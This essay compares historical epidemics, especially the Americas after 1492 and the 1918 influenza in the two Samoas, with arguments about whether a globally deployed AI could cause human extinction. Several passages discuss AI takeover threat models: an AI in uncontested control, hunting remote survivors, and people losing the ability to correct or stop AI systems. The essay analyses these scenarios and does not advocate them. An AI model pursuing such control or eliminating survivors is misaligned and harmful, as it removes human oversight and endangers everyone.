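# Isolation, uneven susceptibility and slow spread as limits on catastrophe: from contact epidemics to globally deployed AI

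## Regional collapse, global survival and the argument about AI

A contact catastrophe is the loss of a large part of a population after its first contact with outsiders and what they bring, above all new diseases. The best-known case followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas in 1492. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) collects the published estimates by region. Central Mexico lost about 93% of its people by 1650, the Inca heartland about 93% by 1620, and the Jemez province, in the present-day southwestern United States, 87% within a hundred years of contact.

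Humanity as a whole came nowhere near dying out, and world population grew during the century of the collapse. Estimates by different demographers, compiled by the U.S. Census Bureau, put it at 425–540 million in 1500 and 545–579 million in 1600.

The usual explanations for why losses of nine in ten people stayed in one part of the world are distance, differences in vulnerability, and the slow spread of disease. These limits now matter to the debate about artificial intelligence, where some people take humanity's survival so far as a reason for calm. Others reply that an AI running everywhere at once would bypass the limits that kept earlier disasters local. Judging between these views requires understanding what those limits did.

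### The arithmetic of a regional disaster

The death fraction is the number of deaths divided by the population at the start. It is regional or global depending on whose population goes in the denominator, and a simple identity connects the two:

global death fraction = the sum over regions of (share of world population) × (share reached) × (share of those reached who die)

or, in symbols, D = Σ sᵢ × eᵢ × fᵢ. The factor e is exposure, the share of a region's people whom the harmful agent reaches at all. The factor f depends on susceptibility, meaning how likely the agent is to harm the people it reaches. None of this is an empirical claim. The identity holds for a plague, a famine or a machine, and its use is that it forces anyone who says "this would kill everybody" to say which factor they think is large, and where.

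Take the Americas. Koch and colleagues estimate 60.5 million people in 1492 (interquartile range 44.8 to 78.2 million) and about 6 million in 1600, a loss of 54.5 million, or 90%. Set against the Census Bureau's range for 1500, the Americas held between 11% and 14% of humanity, so their term in the sum is

(0.11 to 0.14) × 0.90 ≈ 0.10 to 0.13.

In an article for general readers, The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), the same researchers put the death toll at around 10% of the global population. A reader could easily mistake that 10% for the Americas' share of the world population and take 90% of it. The result, 9%, is slightly too low because the original 10% already counts only the people who died.

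This number is the net loss of population between two estimates a century apart. It is not a count of deaths, because everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, and children were born in between. "The share who die" here means the share by which the population shrank. The loss took the whole century, an average of roughly one percentage point of humanity per decade.

The records also determine only the product of exposure and lethality, e × f, not either factor alone. Nobody knows how many of the surviving tenth were never exposed to the diseases and how many were exposed and survived. Koch and colleagues report that coastal Peru lost only about 10% at first, while epidemics reportedly killed 30–50% of people in the Inca lands in the late 1520s. They interpret this as evidence of localized waves rather than one epidemic that swept a subcontinent. A low early figure may therefore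 mean only that the disease had not arrived yet.

No single disease caused the whole collapse. A new disease typically killed around 30% of a population with no previous exposure to it, and the researchers count at least eight major ones. If each kills 30% of the people still alive, about 6% of the original population survives (0.7⁸). War, slavery and famine also contributed to the deaths.

People tend to overlook the rest of the sum, which covers the 86–89% or so of humanity who lived outside the Americas. Smallpox and measles had reached a great many of them long before, and so many had already acquired immunity that the exchange brought few additional deaths. Their term is close to zero mainly because of this immunity, rather than distance from the disease.

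### What each feature does to the sum

A population is isolated when the harmful agent has no route to it. Its exposure, e, is then zero, so its vulnerability makes no difference. Uneven susceptibility affects f, which can be 0.9 in one region and nearly zero in another with the same exposure.

Slow spread can lower both e and f. A slow-moving agent may die out before it arrives, which lowers e, and people it reaches late may have had warning, or time to learn what helps, which lowers f. But extra time lowers f only if people know or can learn how to respond. Koch and colleagues mention that people in the Americas had no prior knowledge of quarantine, and that some fled along trade routes and into more remote areas, probably taking the epidemics with them.

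The identity also limits the global death toll of a regional disaster. Even if everyone in the Americas had died, the global death fraction would have been at most 14%, because that was the region's share of humanity. Extinction requires e × f to be 1 in every region at once, or so close to 1 that too few people remain to carry on. One sufficiently large refuge prevents it. A refuge is a place where people survive, by luck or by design, a catastrophe that kills most people elsewhere.

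### The argument that AI removes the limits

Set out in steps, the case against taking comfort from history runs like this:

1. Isolation, uneven susceptibility and slow spread kept past losses regional.
2. They worked because the harmful agents travelled with people, at the speed of people and only where people went.
3. A globally deployed AI reaches all populations through shared infrastructure: the networks, cloud services, power grids, software and supply chains on which many regions depend together.
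4. So isolation, uneven susceptibility and slow spread would not limit the harm it does.
5. So the low historical maximum says little about how bad an AI catastrophe could be.

The largest die-offs in history seem to have killed between a tenth and a fifth of humanity, and none did so quickly. In their article in The World, the researchers call the American collapse the largest human mortality event in proportion to world population, but this is doubtful. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the Black Death and the Mongol conquests at about 20% of humanity each, over decades. Demographers disagree about the losses. In the table kept by the U.S. Census Bureau, Jean-Noël Biraben's estimate of world population falls from 443 million in 1340 to 374 million in 1400, a loss of 16%, whereas Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's falls only from 360 million in 1300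 to 350 million in 1400.

The claim that harmful agents travelled with people (premise 2) is true. It holds even in the Americas, where epidemics often spread ahead of the European explorers, because the carriers must often have been indigenous people. But the claim explains only isolation and slow spread. Uneven susceptibility came from differences in which diseases populations had already lived with, not from how the diseases travelled.

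That leaves a gap between premises 3 and 4. If an AI reaches everyone, e = 1 in every region and the identity reduces to D = Σ sᵢ × fᵢ, the average lethality weighted by population, which can still be anything from zero to one. A payment system or a weather forecast may reach billions of people without killing any of them. To conclude that nothing limits the harm, the argument also needs the premise that the AI could do lethal harm at a high and fairly even rate across very different societies. It might do this by acting against people deliberately, or by failing (or being turned off) where they depend on it for food, water or power. Both possibilities are open to dispute, and neither follows from reach alone.

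If past disasters are poor evidence about AI, they do little to show either that it is safe or that it is dangerous, and anyone who thinks the danger is great has to show it on other grounds.

### Numerous, adaptable and dispersed

The opposing argument is that the same record is reassuring. The world's roughly eight billion people live in nearly every climate and feed themselves in many different ways, and this has been enough for humanity to survive every catastrophe so far. If something did to the whole world what contact did to the Americas and killed 90% of people in every region, some 800 million would remain, more than lived on Earth in 1700. Killing the rest would be harder, since the survivors would disproportionately be people the agent had trouble reaching or killing.

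Forecasters have made this point about AI specifically. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, a question-and-answer page on AI risk, quotes one who called the difficulty of killing nearly everyone "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction" among the participants in a large forecasting tournament. These participants argued that sizeable populations in remote and harsh places could survive a nuclear or biological strike directed by an AI. The AI might not bother to go after them, because they would pose no threat to it.

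The page's own reply is that an AI in uncontested control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, and survivors in a remote valley would have to cope with whatever that did to their surroundings. I think this reply focuses on the right issue, because the agent's persistence matters more than its first attack. An epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, so people in a refuge only have to outlast it, whereas a lasting and capable agent could come back or need the land. But the reply assumes uncontested control, which a sceptic would want to see established first. A RAND study has since examined, scenario by scenario, whether an AI could kill the remaining dispersed survivors.

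The argument that "it has sufficed every time" carries some weight, though less than one might think. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, treats past inventions that once looked threatening as a series of trials, none of which ended in extinction. He starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way to express near-ignorance about a probability. After n trials without an extinction, the estimated risk of the next one is 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 0.6% for eighty inventions and about 6% for seven. His own estimates span almost exactly that range, depending on what he counts as a threatening invention. He also calculates that, even on the widest count, a true risk of about 5.5% per invention would have left a 1% chance of no extinctions. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of one in two per invention, but weak evidence against a risk of one in fifty.

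Humanity's past survival is also awkward as evidence. Any historian would find a history of survival, because nobody would be around to compile the record if humanity had died out.

### Who uses history to forecast AI, and how

A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to a new one that their frequency gives a starting estimate. This method is routine for some dangers. *The Extinction Tournament* gives the example of natural plagues, for which centuries of data yield a base rate of about 25% per century, or 20% between now and 2100. A forecaster can then lower that estimate to account for better medicine. AI has no such record, so people who want a base rate for it have to use data from other kinds of events.

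Freitas-Groff made the most systematic attempt to find reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people in every area. He collected six: newly dominant species, known extinction threats such as asteroids and engineered plagues, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products. For each class, he asked how often its members led to extinction or what share of resources they came to control. Contact between human peoples is not among the six, and the closest case is invasive species, which he files under newly dominant species.

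The results depend greatly on the class. Over fifty years, newly dominant species give an average extinction risk of 6.7%, while known extinction threats give about 0.005%. Choices within a class matter nearly as much. Half of all large-animal species died out after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions that the others caused, so one could divide by eight to get 6%. Dividing instead by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%. His priors for AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the estimates.

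Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff concedes part of the point but thinks the exercise still shows what one has to believe to reach a high or a low estimate. The case for worry relies on what humans have done to other animals, and the case for calm on asteroids and supernovae. He gives a reason to think the second comparison is too reassuring, which is that killing every last person is hard to do by accident, but an agent that pursues goals need not rely on accidents. In the terms of the identity, such an agent could seek out the regions where e is still low, which an asteroid cannot do.

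The tournament that produced the argument about remote survivors also revealed similar disagreements. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, between June and October 2022. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, from all causes together; the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction through AI, the two groups' estimates were about 3% and 0.4%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The deaths in the Americas after 1492 were a loss of similar size but took a century, so they do not meet this definition. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, it is doubtful that any recorded event does.

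Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, gave Freitas-Groff a second prize in its AI Worldviews Contest and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. Later evidence has not settled whether the superforecasters or the experts are better forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This result is little help in judging their forecasts for 2100. Even if the world reaches 2100 intact, that would barely help to decide between 3% and 0.4%.

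Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction run from 0.03% to 4%, but his averages for the share of humanity's present resources that an AGI would come to control run from 16% to 26%. People could lose control, meaning they could no longer correct or stop the AI systems that decide what happens to them, even if no one died, so the number of survivors would not show whether people had kept control.

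## Isolation: when distance protected people and when it failed

Isolation reduces exposure to zero. It can happen by accident, when few ships visit a place, or by policy, when a government closes the border. A refuge has to keep the agent out or outlast it, and also sustain its people, possibly for years. People on an island that keeps out a disease can still starve if they need imported fuel and fertiliser to grow food.

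### Protection by accident

Very few places escaped the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 through remoteness alone. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, puts the deaths at 50–100 million, or 3–5% of humanity, most of them in the last six months of 1918. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, found only one area of the South Pacific where no arrival of the disease was reported between 1918 and 1922, the outlying Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. Tripp and Sawchuk (2023), in *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*, list more places that escaped, including the Solomon Islands and the New Hebrides, but they credit some of these escapes to quarantine.

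Long sea voyages gave remote islands most of their protection. An infection on a ship dies out before landfall unless it keeps spreading to new hosts. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (World Health Organization Writing Group, 2006) says quarantine was practical in 1918 partly because many ships had been at sea so long that an outbreak on board was likely to be over.

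A voyage only slightly longer than a disease's incubation period might not keep the disease out, though. In January 1875 the warship HMS Dido took 19 days to sail from Sydney to Fiji, while measles usually incubates for 14. The most senior Fijian chief had caught measles in Australia, and one of his sons fell ill during the voyage, so the ship was still carrying the virus when it arrived. Fiji had no quarantine procedure yet, and measles spread from a meeting of 69 high chiefs and hundreds of their followers to every part of the archipelago. Shanks reports in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases* that it killed between a fifth and a quarter of the population by June.

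Aircraft have since removed most of this protection. By 2009, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, commercial flights reached every Pacific island territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn. Accidental isolation also leaves people without immunity to the diseases it keeps out, so they are vulnerable when one arrives.

### The two Samoas

In 1899 the colonial powers divided the Samoan islands without consulting the Samoans, who continued to marry, visit and attend funerals across the new border. In 1918 the US Navy governed the eastern islands, with about 8,000 people, and a New Zealand military administration governed the western islands, with more than 30,000. Less than 50 km of sea separated them. McLane finds no difference in climate, diet, religion or genes that would have protected the eastern Samoans but not their western relatives.

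During the first week of November 1918, a ship with influenza on board called at the main port of each colony.

The Sonoma reached Pago Pago, in American Samoa, from San Francisco on 3 November. Fourteen people had fallen ill on the way and one had died. Washington had sent no orders about influenza, but the governor, John Poyer, had read about it in newspapers that came by ship and in daily radio briefings, and had ordered a quarantine at the end of October. His staff put two people who still had pneumonia into strict isolation. They held the passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days, took their temperatures, fumigated their belongings and let nobody else ashore. No one on land caught the disease.

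The Talune reached Apia, in the west, from Auckland on 7 November. Officials in Fiji had quarantined it on the way, but officials in Apia imposed no restrictions and sick passengers went ashore, according to NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa*. The port health officer knew little about the threat. McLane's *A blunder which amounts to a crime* reports that the ship's papers from Auckland did not mention the epidemic there, and that the captain had told sick passengers and crew to hide their illness to avoid a delay.

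Within a week the disease was epidemic on the main island. At one girls' school near Apia, it infected all but one of the 104 pupils. Estimates of the toll differ because the number of deaths and the size of the population are both uncertain. NZHistory gives 8,500 deaths, or 22% of the population, while McLeod and colleagues give 19–22%. The commission that investigated the disaster counted 7,542 deaths up to the end of 1918, as reported in the newspaper article *Samoan Epidemic*. That is 24.5% of a population of 30,738. Even the lowest of these percentages is the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic.

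American Samoa recorded no deaths at all. At the western rates it would have lost between about 1,500 and 2,000 people.

Judging by the school, exposure in the west was close to 1, so by the death-fraction identity roughly a fifth to a quarter of exposed people would have died. Some of them died because ordinary life broke down. McLeod and colleagues mention shortages of food and medical help, and Shanks reports that the epidemic killed 30% of adult men, 22% of adult women and 10% of children, so it killed many of the people who would normally have found food and nursed the sick. In the east exposure was zero, and there is no reason to think that the share of exposed people who died would have been much lower there if the epidemic had arrived.

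Poyer had limited traffic from Western Samoa by 14 November, and on 23 November, sixteen days after the Talune docked, he stopped it completely. A few days later Robert Logan, New Zealand's governor of Western Samoa, sent his own boat over with mail for an American steamer. Poyer went out to meet it and told the master from two boat-lengths away that landing would mean five days' quarantine for the crew and the mail. The boat took the mail back, and Logan soon cut off radio contact. The American medical staff had volunteered to help in Western Samoa, but Logan's administration never answered, so three doctors and almost thirty assistants sat idle through the epidemic.

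The navy had too few people to watch the coast, so even if it turned back official boats, refugees from the west could still land on a quiet beach, and they had good reason to try. The three district chiefs, Mauga, Satele and Tufele, backed a patrol by Samoan crews, who intercepted boats and sent them to Pago Pago for quarantine. McLane thinks the effort would have failed without them, since a single missed landing could have brought the disease in.

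The two colonies make a good comparison because infected passengers reached both within four days of each other, and what officials at the dock did with them decided the outcome. But closing Pago Pago was much easier than closing Apia would have been. Three times as many foreign ships called at Apia, where planters and shipping agents were hostile to quarantine. Logan had little guidance and no medical advice, and German rule had weakened the chiefs whose help he would have needed. Poyer had hardly any traders to placate, and before the war only 55 to 65 ships a year had entered his harbour from overseas.

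He was also lucky. In 1911 the same port had a rigid quarantine against measles, but the disease got through on a boat that ran between the two colonies. It killed 24 of every 1,000 people on Tutuila, the main island.

### Quarantine elsewhere in the pandemic

McLeod and colleagues studied 11 South Pacific jurisdictions with usable records. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone disembark. Four places had strict quarantines, and all four delayed the disease or kept it out. The table compares their results with those of four places that had weaker controls or none.

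| Place | Border policy | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Continental Australia | Strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | November 1918 | 52 |
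| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | November 1918 | 220 |

Border policy can determine whether and when people are exposed to a disease, but it cannot explain all the differences in this table. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet the share of its population that died was only about a thirtieth of Western Samoa's, even though both places let the disease in.

Delay seems to have helped places that the virus eventually reached. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection of August 1919 was milder than the one on the mainland. The virus may have weakened over time, although McLeod and colleagues have no good data to confirm it. It is uncertain whether the virus reached American Samoa in 1920, because nobody could identify strains at the time.

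*Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, finds that most maritime quarantines that year failed, so four successes out of four do not show that quarantine usually worked. The judgement that it worked in those four cases came from local health officials, who had an interest in reaching it. Some governments acted after the virus was already in the country. Others let in people who were infected but did not yet have symptoms. The partial quarantines of Fiji and Tahiti had the same flaw, because officials routinely released passengers who seemed well. When the Talune stopped at Suva, in Fiji, the authorities quarantined its passengers at the wharf but let Fijian labourers unload the cargo. Some of the Fijian labourers on board were sick by the time the ship reached Apia.

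### Why cutting travel is rarely enough

*Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009) examines how well 17 Pacific island territories could protect themselves by admitting fewer people instead of using quarantine, in a modern pandemic that lasts up to a year and spreads by air. Its model calculates the probability that an island escapes the pandemic altogether from the number of infected travellers who would land there, how long each would remain contagious, and how likely each would be to start a major outbreak.

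An island's chance of escaping a pandemic depends on how many travellers arrive and on the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. At an R0 of 1.5, it has an even chance of escaping if 380 travellers arrive during the whole pandemic. At 2.25 the number falls to 155, and at 3.0 to 115.

These thresholds are enough to reconstruct most of the results. If each arrival carries the same small and independent risk of starting an outbreak, the chance of escape halves with every further batch of that size:

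escape probability = 0.5^(N / H)

where N is the number of arrivals and H is the number that gives an even chance. Tonga had 63,451 arrivals in a year. Cutting them by 99% leaves about 635, and with H = 380 the formula gives 31%, against the 32% that Eichner and colleagues report. The risk per traveller is tiny, about 1 in 550, but even a nearly closed border lets in enough travellers for it to add up.

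With travel down by 99%, only six of the 17 territories were more likely than not to escape at an R0 of 1.5, and only four at an R0 of 3.0. A 79% cut, similar to the voluntary fall in travel between Hong Kong and the United States during the SARS outbreak, gave only Tuvalu a better than even chance, and only at the lowest R0. American Samoa, with 72,800 arrivals in 2006, had a 27% chance even under the most favourable assumptions.

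Reducing travel delays an epidemic's arrival only briefly. In another model that Eichner and colleagues cite, a 99% cut delays it by about three weeks when R0 is around 2. Infections abroad grow exponentially, so a hundredfold cut in travellers helps only until the infected share of travellers has grown a hundredfold, which takes fewer than seven doublings.

These results are consistent with what happened in 1918, because the model leaves out quarantine, screening and vaccines. Cutting travel reduces N, quarantine reduces the risk each traveller brings, and the two effects multiply. If Tonga combined its 99% cut with a quarantine that caught nine in ten infected arrivals, its chance of escape would be 89% by the formula. Checking for symptoms would help much less, because nearly three-quarters of infected arrivals in the model have none. Stopping every visibly sick traveller would raise Tonga's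 chance only from 32% to 46%.

Complete closure avoids these odds if it holds, but a government has to decide on it before knowing how bad the disease is. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2017) estimated the costs and benefits for New Zealand. In its milder scenario, the death rate was half that of 1918 and 12,400 people died. Closing the border to passengers for 26 weeks and then waiting for tourism to recover left the country NZ$9.3 billion better off if closure kept the disease out. If closure failed and prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the country was NZ$3.7 billion worse off. On those figures, closure is worthwhile on average if its chance of success is above about 28%.

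In a pandemic ten times as deadly, closing the border was worth the cost even when it failed. Those results assume that cargo keeps moving, with crews kept away from the population. With all trade stopped, successful closure still had a net benefit of NZ$54 billion in the deadliest scenario, but 26 weeks of closure was no longer worth the cost in an intermediate scenario three times as deadly as the mildest. Much of the benefit of closing an island's border therefore depends on continuing to trade goods.

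### COVID-19 and Pitcairn

Many governments closed their borders during the COVID-19 pandemic. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, cites evidence that the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. It suggests that social cohesion and a government's perceived legitimacy may be the reason. American Samoa in 1918 fits poorly with the link to democracy, since Poyer was close to being a dictator, but it is consistent with the suggested reason, because people obeyed the chiefs who made his quarantine work.

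Pitcairn, a British territory in the South Pacific with fewer than 50 residents, is an extreme case of isolation. The nearest airport is about 36 hours away by freighter. *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024) is an account by people who took part in the response, including the island's nurse. The Island Council imposed strict travel measures on 12 March 2020 and kept the border mostly closed for two years, though cargo ships kept running. The few people still allowed in, mainly returning residents, had to test and quarantine before departure, at sea and on arrival.

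COVID-19 vaccines reached Pitcairn in May 2021 after a 15,000 km journey, and 37 of the 44 people then on the island took them. The border reopened on 31 March 2022. The first cases came that July, 28 months after the closure, when two returning residents tested negative on the ship and positive on shore later the same day. A second outbreak in April 2023 infected about half the population. By mid-2024 the island still had no hospital admissions or deaths from the disease.

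Isolation eventually failed, but it delayed the virus until the islanders had vaccines and antiviral drugs that had not existed in March 2020. They were therefore less susceptible by the time they were exposed. It is impossible to tell how many lives the delay saved because, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge, a community this small might have had no deaths anyway. But about half the residents were over 60, and the nearest referral hospital was more than 2,000 km away.

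The closure was hard on such a small place. Tourism stopped, families spent long periods apart, and for two years residents could not leave for cataract surgery, joint replacements or mammograms. Britain supplied the vaccines, the protective equipment and monthly credits to make up for lost income.

### From closed border to refuge

Pitcairn's residents fish, farm and are used to supply ships not arriving, so they could probably feed themselves for quite a while if the outside world disappeared. Their prospects after that would be poor, because the 2023 census counted 31 people, none under 18 and only five under 41. An island can be well protected from a catastrophe and still be unable to sustain a population, let alone rebuild an industrial society.

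Researchers who study refuges try to identify places that could do both. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who also worked on the New Zealand cost model, scored island nations on their location, population, resources and society to judge which would make the best refuges from an extreme pandemic. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. These scores rank the islands against one another but do not give the probability that any of them would survive.

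Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green put more weight on variety. The world has many islands, which differ in climate and remoteness, so a disaster that overwhelms most of them might miss one. But islands also have their own risks, such as tsunamis and diseases that birds carry.

Nick Beckstead has questioned whether building special refuges would add much. Such a refuge would matter only if a catastrophe killed nearly everyone outside it, spared the people inside, and left a world in which they could recover. Few disasters would meet all three conditions, and in those that did, submarine crews, existing bunkers and remote communities may already provide some of the same insurance. His argument is about the value of adding another refuge, so the ones we already have could still be important. It is weaker for a danger that would defeat all the existing refuges for the same reason.

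Jehn and colleagues widened the question from pandemics to include events that block sunlight (nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts) and events that destroy infrastructure. A database search returned 3,200 documents. Screening cut these to 147, and a full reading left 75. Specialists added 77 that the search had missed, for a total of 152. The reviewers recorded every factor that a document linked to resilience, even if only one document mentioned it, and counted how often the literature named each country or described features that the country has.

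Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place is resilient to every catastrophe they considered. Australia does well against the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. The count of countries is weak evidence for a ranking because it partly reflects which countries researchers chose to study, and Jehn and colleagues describe it as illustrative. The conclusion that no place is resilient to everything is more reliable because it does not depend on the ranking.

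No place is best overall because the desirable features conflict. Remoteness keeps out infected travellers. Industrial capacity, another advantage in the review, lets a society adapt its production. Breweries and paper mills can switch to making food, and plants that refine cooking oil can make biodiesel. But industry tends to grow near people and trade routes, where a pandemic arrives early, and remote islands seldom have much of it.

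What protects people from the immediate impact can also hold back the recovery. A closed border is useful during an outbreak, but it makes it harder to get a spare part from abroad when a pump breaks. The review also finds support for two conflicting ways of organising authority: a clear hierarchy between levels of government, which makes coordination easier, and decentralised decisions, which avoid a single point of failure. American Samoa had some of each in 1918, when one man could close the port overnight and chiefs could act along the coast.

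Jehn and colleagues do not include AI among the hazards they assess. The nearest is a large-scale cyberattack, which they treat as one possible cause of infrastructure loss. We therefore cannot assume that their conclusions about islands apply to AI, and their ranking depends heavily on dangers that travel by air and sea.

### What isolation requires

Influenza could cross 50 km of water only if an infected person came by boat, so Poyer and the chiefs could keep it out by controlling boats. They didn't need to understand the disease to do this, and nobody in 1918 knew that a virus caused it.

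For isolation to work, the carrier also has to pass a point where someone can stop it. Pago Pago was the only legal port of entry, and patrols closed off the beaches. According to *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations*, a pandemic today would most likely enter a small island state through a single airport or seaport. A country with long land borders has no such single point of entry. Even at a good checkpoint, guards have to hold people long enough for infections that were not visible on arrival to show.

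Someone also has to raise the alarm before the carrier lands. Influenza caught Western Samoa unprepared in 1918, even though it had a cable link and American Samoa did not. New Zealand had made influenza a notifiable disease two days before the Talune docked, but nobody told officials in Apia. In American Samoa, Governor Poyer had pieced together his own warning from old newspapers and radio bulletins.

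Messages still crossed these borders after they closed to people. Poyer followed the epidemic through radiograms from the American consul in Apia while turning away Apia's mailbags. A century later, Pitcairn's governor attended a public meeting by video link, and its medical staff joined regular online conferences with specialists overseas. These contacts were safe because neither virus could travel by radio or internet. Software can travel that way, so a patrol boat could not stop a harmful AI from reaching an island through its network connection. The islanders could cut the connection, but they would lose the kind of communication that brought Poyer his warning and Pitcairn its medical advice.

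## Uneven susceptibility and the people who brought the disease

Distance cannot keep out software. How much this matters depends on how much distance protected people in earlier disasters. After 1492 it gave less protection than one might expect, because most of humanity had already been exposed to the diseases that devastated the peoples of the Americas.

### 1492 with fast ships

Suppose ships in 1492 could reach any port in the world within a day, and people used them constantly. Smallpox, measles and the other diseases that struck the Americas would have reached nearly every population on Earth within a few years. Exposure, the e in the death-fraction identity, would have been close to 1 everywhere.

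Most of humanity would still have survived. Smallpox and measles circulated permanently in much of Europe, Asia and Africa, where most adults had caught them as children and become immune. A ship that brought smallpox to a city that already had it would have added few deaths. In the Americas the epidemics would have come faster, with less time to recover between them, so the death rate there might have exceeded the actual 90%. Even so, deaths in the Americas could have amounted to at most 14% of the world's population, little more than the actual 10–13%.

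Other populations also lacked immunity. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) gives figures for Hawaii and Iceland. Hawaii's population fell from possibly 800,000 in 1778 to 40,000 in 1885. Iceland had too few people for smallpox to persist, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 36% of the population in a single year. If their populations in 1500 matched these later counts, Hawaii and Iceland together would have made up about 0.2% of humanity, so adding them and other small isolated populations would probably change the total very little.

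Distance also helped to create the disaster. If fast ships had existed for thousands of years, smallpox and measles would have been childhood diseases on both sides of the Atlantic, and no continent would have been full of adults who had never been exposed to them. Jones considers a more modest scenario in which Chinese explorers carried Eurasian diseases to the Americas in the 1420s, which would have given the survivors two generations to recover before Europeans came to colonise them. So e and f are not independent, because centuries in which e was zero helped to make f so high when contact came.

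The source population, the people among whom a disease was already common, had to survive almost by definition, because if smallpox had killed nearly everyone in Europe, no sailors would have been left to carry it abroad. Europeans still died in large numbers as they gained immunity. Smallpox killed some 60 million of them in the eighteenth century alone, according to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of North Carolina. These deaths occurred in every generation and mostly in childhood, while people in the Americas met several such diseases within decades.

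The epidemics that followed 1492 are therefore a poor guide to an agent that is new to everyone. The influenza of 1918 came closer to being new to everyone, since it struck every inhabited continent and no large population had lived with it for centuries. It killed no more than 3–5% of humanity because, in most places, a fairly small share of the people it infected died.

Premise 1 of the argument about AI, that isolation, uneven susceptibility and slow spread kept past losses regional, therefore needs amending. For diseases already common in the Old World, uneven susceptibility was the main reason losses stayed regional, and isolation had largely determined who was susceptible. Even without distance between populations, those epidemics would not have become global catastrophes, because a long history with the same diseases protected people in the Old World. Nobody has such a history with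 an AI more capable than any yet built.

### What "virgin soil" means

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the usual explanation its modern form in 1976. He defined virgin-soil epidemics as those that strike people who have had no previous contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". Later writers often shortened this to "no immunity", and Jones points out that this phrase conflates several different claims.

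The best-supported part concerns adaptive immunity, the protection the body builds after exposure to a particular germ. Where smallpox was endemic, most people caught it in infancy or childhood. Many viral infections are milder at that age, infants have some antibodies from their mothers, and adults who had already had smallpox could nurse them. Most survived and rarely caught it again. Where smallpox was new, people of all ages could fall ill together, including the adults who would normally farm, cook and care for the sick. Smallpox and measles are also more often fatal in adults than in school-age children.

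Some people then die because nobody can look after them. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns, in a passage reproduced by the National Library of Medicine, describes families in which everyone was sick at once and nobody could fetch water or prepare food. A Nahuatl account in the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* describes people in Mexico starving because they could not get up to look for food. Dobyns also notes that those who recovered from the smallpox of 1520 were immune to smallpox but not to measles, plague or influenza.

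There is little evidence for the stronger claim that Native Americans had inherited weaker defences because their ancestors had not gone through these epidemics. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* nevertheless describes a version of this claim, an "innate susceptibility", as the most widely accepted explanation of the collapse. When measles first reached isolated Yanomami communities in Venezuela and Brazil in 1968, many people died, but the geneticist James Neel found no sign of an inborn weakness to the disease. The immunologist Francis Black later found normal immune responses to measles, and to several vaccines, among the Yanomami and other Amazonian peoples.

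Europeans may not have had enough time to evolve much resistance either. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, and Jones thinks it unlikely that natural selection could have produced a decisive advantage by the sixteenth. Tuberculosis is a harder case, because researchers did find unusually weak cellular immunity to it among the Yanomami. They acknowledged that heavy parasitic infection, rather than genes, might have been the cause.

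Adaptive immunity cannot fully explain the uneven susceptibility. It gives lasting protection against only a small number of viral infections, and most bacterial diseases leave little or none. People on any continent can get pneumonia and diarrhoea repeatedly, and these illnesses may have caused many of the deaths.

Crosby knew much of this and ended his article by emphasising environmental causes, including malnutrition and the chaos of colonisation. Later historians have cited the article both for and against immunological weakness as an explanation.

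### War, hunger and lost births

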